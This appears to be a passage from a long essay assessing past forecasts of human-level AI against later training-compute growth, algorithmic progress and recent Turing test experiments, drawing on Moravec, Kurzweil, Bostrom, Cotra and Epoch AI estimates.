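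| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Total over 10^9 seconds | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | 10^23 | GPT-3, 2020: 3 × 10^23 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, 2020) | 10^24 | passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil, 1999) | 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023: 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure, 1998) | 10^26 | Grok-3, February 2025: 4.6 × 10^26 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Grok-3 are estimates by Epoch AI. It rates the GPT-4 estimate as less precise, so that estimate's close match with Kurzweil's number means little. GPT-3 may not have been the first AI system of any kind to pass 10^23. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model estimated to have passed 10^26, and projected that about 30 notable models would pass it by the start of 2027.

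Grok 4 still has the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI reported that training compute among the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which suggests that the biggest runs of 2026 took 10^27 operations or more. That would equal at least 10,000 human lifetimes of brain computation by Moravec's estimate, or at least ten by Bostrom's upper figure.

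GPT-3 was far from human-level AI, even though its training used about three times as much computation as Moravec estimated a human brain performs in 32 years, so the first row does not show that his estimate predicted GPT-3. GPT-3 also learned from very different material than a person does. Its training text comes to 300 tokens for every second of those 32 years, far more language than anyone could hear or read. A lifetime's computation also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. Moravec thought this inheritance was limited, because a genome of a few billion bits cannot specify how 100 billion neurons connect, but evolution took a very long time to produce that genome.

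Still, a forecaster could have done this calculation in 1998, and it would have improved the dates. Fitting 32 years of learning into a three-month training run requires a computer 127 times as fast as the brain, however fast the brain is. That adds seven doublings to the forecast. The table applies this to Bostrom's supercomputer, using his starting machine and doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

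| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Date for running a brain | Date for training one in three months | Actual training run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2007 | 2011 to 2017 | 2020 |
| 10^17 | 2014 to 2022 | 2021 to 2032 | 2025 |

The developers reached the lower total three years after its range ended and the higher total well within its range. They used computers built for AI rather than record scientific supercomputers, and the figures of 32 years and three months are easier to choose in hindsight. But even using 18 years instead of 32 would lower the total by less than one doubling. Counting training mainly moves dates that had passed uneventfully, such as 2004 to 2007, closer to the years when AI began to improve quickly.

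### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training compute in a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats her method as a later version of the one that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg pioneered, though it also repeats the mistaken claim that Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010. Cotra forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, but later writers usually treat her date as one for human-level AI.

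The blogger Scott Alexander explained and assessed Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She first had to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, the "anchors". One was the computation in a human lifetime, as in the calculation above. Another was the computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived, since evolution needed all those animals to produce the human brain. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, because these tiny worms are so numerous. This anchor is more than fifteen orders of magnitude larger than the lifetime one.

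Between these extremes, she started from the brain's computing power and asked how long each of the AI's practice attempts would have to last. An AI that can learn from one-second attempts needs little computation for each one, but an AI that has to learn to plan may need attempts that last a day or a year before it finds out whether it succeeded. For the same number of attempts, practising day-long tasks takes 86,400 times as much computation as practising one-second tasks.

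Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training. She multiplied three quantities that grow over time:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when better methods let a developer get the same result with half the operations. A training run of a given size then has twice as much effective compute. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the amount required. This approach allows for growing budgets, which Moravec's $1,000 threshold did not, and replaces part of the software lag with a growth rate that researchers can measure.

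Her median date was 2053 according to Alexander, though other writers round it to about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own forecast to 2040. Tom Davidson revised the model in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy by adding the effect of AI on AI research. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. AI systems would help to supply it by improving chips and algorithms along the way. The revision moved the median to 2043.

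### Why Cotra's date was probably too late

Alexander thinks that Cotra was right about most of the model but that her date was about twenty years too late. He used John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model to compare the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with those that Epoch AI later measured. The assumed figure for training compute in the table below was calculated by dividing the other two and is not Alexander's own.

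| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in doublings. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Epoch AI's newer estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute would widen the gap further, because with the same algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

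Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of training runs, which Cotra and Davidson left out. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months are probably uneconomic, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Leading models are due to reach that limit around 2027, so this source of growth can't last long.

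Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, which meant the amount had halved about every 16 months. That is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, but Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI and optimise for it.

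The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Alexander's explanation is that measured progress depends heavily on the task's difficulty. By 2019 researchers had already found the easy improvements for a task at AlexNet's level, while frontier language models still had a lot of room to improve. A threefold improvement a year halves the computation required about every seven and a half months, so even the unadjusted halving time of 16 months would have been much too slow.

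Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things, although his main objection was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later argued that using single values for variables such as algorithmic progress made the model too confident. This seems right, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026, and a wide range for the rate of algorithmic progress would have raised that figure.

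The anchors had attracted much of the criticism but mattered less. The high and low ones roughly cancelled out, and Alexander reports that the result hardly changes if he keeps only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized system that practises tasks lasting hours to days. He was unsure whether the averaging had worked or was just lucky.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox started from a version of the model that predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. It assumed growth of 2.5-fold a year, against a measured 12-fold, which was even slower than the growth assumed in Alexander's comparison. Correcting the growth rates was only one of the two changes Crox made, and it moved the date only to late 2034.

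He also cut the effective compute required from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used the model's own scale to work out how much further they had to go. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to 2028. Crox then considered faster and slower scenarios, including some in which growth in computing slows, and arrived at an average of 2030.

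Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence, and considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His forecast uses measured growth rates, but the 2030 date also depends on an expert's impression of how capable AI already was.

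## How enough hardware was supposed to produce intelligence

A computer as fast as a brain does nothing intelligent until somebody programs it, so the forecasters also needed a claim about software. Moravec claimed in the abstract of his 1998 paper that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster computers. If he was right, the software should follow soon after the hardware.

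### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec first had to explain why AI had progressed so slowly while computers improved so quickly. Computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but he argued that AI researchers got almost none of that increase because they kept moving to cheaper machines of about the same speed.

| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
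| 1950s | IBM 704 | that of a supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | about $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Military funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and a growing number of research groups had to share what was left. By 1990 a 1 MIPS machine cost so little that researchers had no need for a cheaper one and began to get faster machines instead. The power available to a single AI program then roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

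AI programs improved over the same years. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles did, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text became good at the end of the 1980s, at about 10 MIPS, using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 the speech program Sphinx II, running on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry, could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings.

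The thirty-year freeze is weak evidence by itself, because researchers with shrinking budgets may make slow progress for many reasons besides slow computers. Chess is a useful comparison because companies such as IBM and AT&T lent their best machines to chess programmers throughout the period. Chess programs improved steadily, from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec attributed this to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. That increase is 23 doublings, or about 80 rating points per doubling if the whole improvement came from speed.

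### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy had rejected the argument when Moravec first made it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. A billion times the speed of a PDP-10 is about 10^15 operations per second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip now does in 16-bit arithmetic. Nobody has produced human-level AI by running the programs of 1976 on an H100, so McCarthy was right about this.

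Nothing since has supported McCarthy's other view, that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for AI. DeepSeek's R1 needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a PDP-10 would take at least 20 hours to produce one token, even if it had enough memory to hold the model. McCarthy did accept that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in computing power.

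McCarthy's best point was that if speed were the only thing missing, a slow version of the program should already work. Moravec estimated that a full analysis of one picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, on the laboratory's computer. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer machine, the KL-10, would need only about nine hours. Moravec should therefore have been able to demonstrate his solution to vision on one picture.

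Moravec's 1998 paper provides unintended evidence that this was a good test. By then, programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene in about an hour at 10 MIPS. That is 3.6 × 10^10 instructions, which a PDP-10 could have carried out in ten hours, leaving aside its small memory. The hardware of the 1970s was fast enough for a slow demonstration, but researchers lacked the program.

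Still, faster computers may have helped researchers find the program as well as run it. A programmer who gets each result in four seconds instead of ten hours can test hundreds of ideas a day instead of a few a week.

### Were Moravec's examples typical?

Hanson suspected in 1998 that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought such work needed more computing power than was available. They worked instead on problems where they believed the main obstacle was the program's lack of knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on the huge amount somebody still had to enter. There was no particular reason to expect faster computers to help with that. In one project of this kind, Cyc, staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb.

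Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and required trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec's claim about hardware also applied to collecting those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly but conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second.

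That figure is his own estimate of the brain's computing power, so he did not expect brain-equivalent hardware to produce AI by itself. He expected gradual progress, with each improvement in robots paying for the next. He thought trial and error would work because evolution had produced human intelligence through a limited number of survival experiments, at most about 10^18 by his count.

Language models have since shown that Hanson and Moravec were both partly right. These models acquire their knowledge by training on text, so more computing power let developers put far more knowledge into a program than Cyc's staff could have typed. But the text came from vast numbers of people who wrote it for other reasons and put it on the internet, not from faster AI hardware.

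Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a counterexample. It had promised machines that would perform enormous numbers of logical inferences per second, but little came of it. Moravec answered that scale mattered more than most AI researchers thought. He argued that nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence, even though a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, and AI programs had been short of computing power by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good reason to think that an intelligent program needs enough computing power, but not that having it will produce one. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than people but lack human-level language or abstract understanding.

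### Trading researchers for computers

When Hanson asked about firing most researchers to buy supercomputers for the rest, Moravec first answered that such machines had been less useful than they looked. In 1992 he had tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but communication delays between them limited it to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS for the ordinary workstation on his desk.

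He also estimated that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would gain about seven years, since a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. But he thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still have ten times as much computing power each, a gain of more than three years.

In his toy model, Moravec assumed that a researcher costs the same $100,000 a year as a 100-MIPS workstation and that the price of computing halves every year. The funder starts with 1,000 researchers and can dismiss some of them to buy bigger computers for the others. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

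| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year AI arrives | Researcher-years of work | Output needed from each per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 workstation | 20 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 times | 19 | 9,500 | 2.1 times |
| 125 | 8 times | 17 | 2,125 | 9.4 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 14 | 140 | 143 times |

Dismissing half the researchers doubles the computing power available to each of the rest, which saves one year. Dismissing seven-eighths of them saves three years. Cutting the number to ten saves six, but each would have to make discoveries 143 times as fast as a researcher in the first row. Moravec thought this impossible, because many contributions depend on enough people trying for someone to get lucky. He slightly understated the benefit of big computers, since he put the dismissed researchers' computer budgets toward them but not their salaries. Including the salaries would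 bring the dates forward by up to another year.

Hanson called this the start of a model. To finish it, Moravec would have to say how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of successful trials depends on researchers and computing power. Without that information, we can't use the model to find the best plan. For example, if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the cheapest plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became affordable.

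The model also keeps the budget fixed, whereas AI companies have increased both of the things it trades off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites headcount growth of roughly 140% a year at these companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Allen and Kurzweil on understanding the brain

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, by working out how it operates and copying the principles. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized this view in a 2011 article. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought science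 would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain well enough by 2045. They expected something more like a slowdown, which they called the "complexity brake", because each advance in understanding a complicated natural system tends to make the next one harder.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only a 2001 essay. According to AI Impacts, the book argues that the resolution of brain-scanning tools doubles every year and that databases of scans and models double in size about as often. Kurzweil also disputed that software improves slowly. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

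The example is good evidence that hardware is not the only thing that improves exponentially. But planning problems have a precise mathematical definition, whereas Kurzweil needed exponential growth in the understanding of the brain. Doubling the number of scans does not double scientists' understanding. Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscientists would not quickly produce a blueprint, but AI developers have since made rapid progress without one, using a method much closer to building from scratch.

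### Other routes to the software

Bostrom's approach also drew on the brain, but it required much less detail about it than Kurzweil's. He thought a machine could learn as a child does if it had the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could already supply. He doubted that the initial structure had to be complicated, because the cortex seems to start out as a general-purpose learner. For example, when experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features.

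The remaining question was which learning rules to use. Most artificial neural networks learned by backpropagation, which measures the error in a network's output and works backwards to adjust each connection. Bostrom thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. It also needed someone to supply the correct output for every example. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, might scale better, probably with some form of learning from rewards. He guessed that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012.

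AlexNet made 2012 important for a different reason by starting the rapid growth of deep learning. It had 650,000 neurons, and its creators trained it by backpropagation. Developers have since used backpropagation to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Text also solved the problem of supplying correct outputs, because the correct output for a model that predicts the next token is the token that follows in the text. Bostrom was wrong about which method would scale, but largely right that a general learner could acquire most of its abilities from data.

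Moravec had noticed the shift towards learning as well. He wrote that the best 1-MIPS programs were hand-made, while programs at 100 MIPS had too many settings for people to adjust, and learning adjusted them better. But he did not expect neural networks to do the learning. In his reply to Sandberg, he wrote that structures more specialised for particular situations seemed "much superior for robots". He thought the brain used shallow masses of slow components because it had no alternative, whereas a robot had a fast serial processor. Hardware later moved instead towards parallel chips, which suit neural networks.

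Legg's expectations came closest to what happened. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that scientists already had a fairly good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). He thought the cortex was much harder to understand, and doubted that the neuroscientists studying it would help AI much for at least five years. He therefore expected machine learning to provide a substitute in the form of "hierarchical temporal generative models", which learn to predict sequences at several levels of abstraction. These would work alongside reinforcement learning.

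A large language model is a deep network that learns to predict sequences, and developers now improve it further with reinforcement learning. Legg foresaw this combination but not the details. He named deep belief networks and several other techniques as candidates, but current language models use none of them and are instead based on the Transformer, which dates from 2017. His guess of ten years for the predictive part was about right, since GPT-3 appeared in 2020. He treated neuroscience as a source of hints about what could work, not as a blueprint, so his forecast depended much less on progress in brain research than Kurzweil's did.

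### Hardware and algorithms in chess

Chess is one of the few fields where anyone can separate the contributions of hardware and software, because old programs still run on new computers. In a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Paul Christiano used measurements by another enthusiast, Hippke, to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016. Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 using about 50 times less computation, and somebody with newer hardware could have won while spending well over 1,000 times less on it. By this measure, hardware contributed at least ten doublings and software between five and six.

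But when Christiano asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015, he found that better software mattered far more, because no realistic amount of computing power would make the old program that strong.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the new one. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became about eight times as fast at running chess programs. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so hardware supplied 38% of the doublings, within Hippke's own estimate of 30% to 50%. He tested only fast games, so the split may be different at tournament speeds.

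In an earlier experiment, Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8 and estimated that it would still play at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994. That computer ran at 100 MIPS at most, compared with the 3 million MIPS Moravec attributed to Deep Blue. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency at chess would then fall from one-thirtieth to about one-millionth, so the comparison no longer supports Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

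In the discussion under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Carl Shulman made a sharper version of Moravec's claim. He argued that forecasters should focus mostly on hardware, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers still steadily produces new algorithms. She also asked whether any amount of hardware would let ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched its users' words to scripted replies, compete with GPT-3.

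Mark Xu, another AI researcher, replied that each algorithm keeps improving with more computing power within a certain range, and gains little beyond it. New algorithms are often not much better than old ones on small computers, but they keep improving on large ones. In his view, new ideas therefore mainly let performance keep rising with hardware. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth trend should persist across completely different algorithms. Xu's reply is weak on this point because it assumes that somebody will always find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it exists.

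### Hardware and algorithms in language models

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency at least threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year. Counted in doublings, cheaper hardware, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated, accounts for 17% of this growth, spending for 38% and algorithms for 45%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar balance between compute and algorithms, with training compute growing about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold.

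Multiplying the three numbers assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation on a small training run as on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small Transformers, removed one later improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. All of them together, including the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7 times.

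They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about eightfold at a low level of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the results give these gains:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers;
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from;
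- 2.6-fold from all the improvements that work equally well at any scale.

The product is about 3,400, and the two gains that depend on scale account for 88% of its logarithm. For a small run of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the decade might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware that doubles every two years.

This supports Xu's account and, to a large extent, Moravec's. The Transformer would have looked like a modest improvement to a researcher in the 1990s, because its main advantage appears only with more computing power than anyone had then. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho noted that the conclusions are extrapolated to a scale at least five orders of magnitude above that of the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 operations. The experiments also omitted reinforcement learning and relied on other researchers'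 estimates for the effect of better data. A literature survey, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the most important algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much a model's score on a broad knowledge test depended on its training compute, release date and developer. Among the best models, training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. That compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, while industry-wide improvements had made training 7.5 times more efficient.

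The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. The comparison starts with Meta's Llama 2, whose 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens imply about 8 × 10^23 operations. A 5,000-fold increase would put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used about as much computing power as Grok 4, the increase was only 600-fold. Computing power would still account for about three-quarters of the combined doublings, so the conclusion still holds.

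Mertens and colleagues found that better methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Part of the reason may be distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves computation for the small model's developer, but someone has to train the large model first.

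Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend heavily on what researchers measure. The lowest estimate in the next table is for very small training runs. The highest is from MIRI, the successor to the Singularity Institute, whose paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach a given level of ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the estimates for image recognition and for language models up to 2023.

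| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Language models trained with 10^16 operations (Gundlach and colleagues) | about 1.3-fold |
| Language models at the scale of notable models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1-fold |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold |
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Shared progress, 2023 to 2024 (Mertens and colleagues) | about 3.5-fold |
| All training, including reinforcement learning (Ho's best guess) | 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 |
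| Cheapest model at a given level of ability (MIRI) | about 60-fold |

Ho doubted that better algorithms alone could explain his best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. He thought much of the gain came from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the benefit of updating a model's design from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2 with the benefit of updating its training text. The old text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The new text came from the whole internet, filtered by a program trained to select the passages most likely to improve a model. Better text accounted for most of the improvement, though Patel and Han called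 it naive to conclude that work on model design had mattered much less.

If they are right, Hanson's suspicion that knowledge might be the limit was a better objection than Moravec's reply suggested. Developers use a lot of computing power to filter and generate text, so data depends partly on hardware. But they also spend billions of dollars collecting and producing data, and none of the early forecasts included that cost or the time it would take.

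## How close AI has come to what was described

AI as of late 2026 comes much closer to some of these forecasts than to others, because the forecasters predicted different events. It is easy to grade a forecast against the wrong event. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, counts Moravec's 1988 forecast as missed, on the mistaken assumption that its deadline was 2010.

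Moravec described the most complete machine, a robot that could see, move around, handle objects and reason as well as a person. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test, conducted entirely in text. Legg predicted roughly human-level general AI, without requiring a body. Bostrom set the highest intellectual standard, a superintelligence that would outdo the best people even in scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills.

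### The terms of Kurzweil's bet

The event Kurzweil predicted has the most exact definition, because he bet on it. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and it goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

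*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in between, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates may invent their life stories. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

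- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median rank at least as high as two of the three foils, after each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human.

The ranking is the harder condition. A computer could convince all three judges that it was human and still fail if each of them ranked it the least human of the four candidates. Even a computer that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes fail through bad luck, since it has to finish in the top half of the ranking or tie for a place in it. A session consists of at least three such trials. No rule sets how many of them the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide.

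In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil rejected the claim, although it would have supported his prediction. He published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot and said he expected a long period of dubious claims like this one.

Kurzweil's bet is still open. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

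### Turing tests since 2025

Researchers have meanwhile run shorter tests under controlled conditions, and language models have passed them. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports experiments in which each judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular humanlike character, judges chose it 73% of the time, whereas they would have chosen it about half the time by guessing.

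The instructions made most of the difference. Without them, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Judges picked even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with no understanding of the conversation, over a real person in 23% of its games, slightly more often than they picked GPT-4o. This suggests that a five-minute test is weak. The researchers also ran a 15-minute version, and nearly 500 people took part across the experiments. Bergen thought the models could appear human but might be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

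A Finnish experiment from May 2026 weakens Bergen's point. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own instructions, adding only that its answers should be about as long as the other player's. They had expected the model to fail, because relatively little Finnish text is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided.

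| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Kurzweil's bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 minutes, or 15 in a second study | 30 to 100 minutes a game, but about five questions | two hours with each candidate |
| Human rivals | one | one | three |
| Judges | students and paid online participants | volunteers from a university's list | three people chosen by the committee |
| To pass | judges pick the AI at least as often as the person | judges do no better than chance | convince two of three judges and rank level with or above two foils |

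The Finnish result is the stronger of the two but still falls well short of what the bet requires. Its 36 games are too few to rule out that judges are right about 64% of the time and wrong 28%. The judges also asked very few questions for the time they spent, partly because each was also answering someone else's questions.

The study's participants were not very good judges, either. About a third of their assessments relied on language, most often on whether an answer used colloquial Finnish, and among these, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. When participants probed for known weaknesses of language models, right verdicts led by 29 points. A judge who had read the study would probably do better, and Kapor's side will have a say in choosing the judges.

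The models might also do worse on some subjects. *Why I Think I Will Win* (Kapor, 2002) argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. Kapor doubted that a machine without a body could do this, because so much of what people talk about comes from physical experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers that gives his view some support. The language model got the facts and the slang right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

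Both experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the results probably understate what a computer could do under the bet's rules today. Kurzweil's forecast seems partly met. Three years before his deadline, computers pass the Turing test in the form that researchers usually run, but nobody has shown that one can convince a well-prepared judge that it is human over two hours.

Passing the Turing test now means less than Kurzweil expected. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system is rather than how intelligent it is, and notes that the models won partly by making humanlike mistakes. Researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*. These are objections to Kurzweil's choice of test, and they don't make his forecast about it wrong.

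### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029, though in a 2024 interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he said that it "turns out to be pessimistic". He also called the Turing test poorly defined and said a pass would count only once most people agreed that it had happened. He expected such agreement to start forming in 2025. Asked whether existing methods were enough for human-level AI, he answered that developers already had the computing power but lacked the data. He didn't present this as a concession, but it is a large one, because he had based his dates on the price of computing.

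Kurzweil now also uses a harder criterion. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time". He said AI did not yet meet this definition but was on course to do so in 2029. No human could meet it, and a machine that did would be well on the way to Bostrom's superintelligence. If AI wins Kurzweil the bet in 2029 but is still worse than experts in a few fields, his 1999 forecast will have been right and his newer one wrong.

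### Legg's minimal and full AGI

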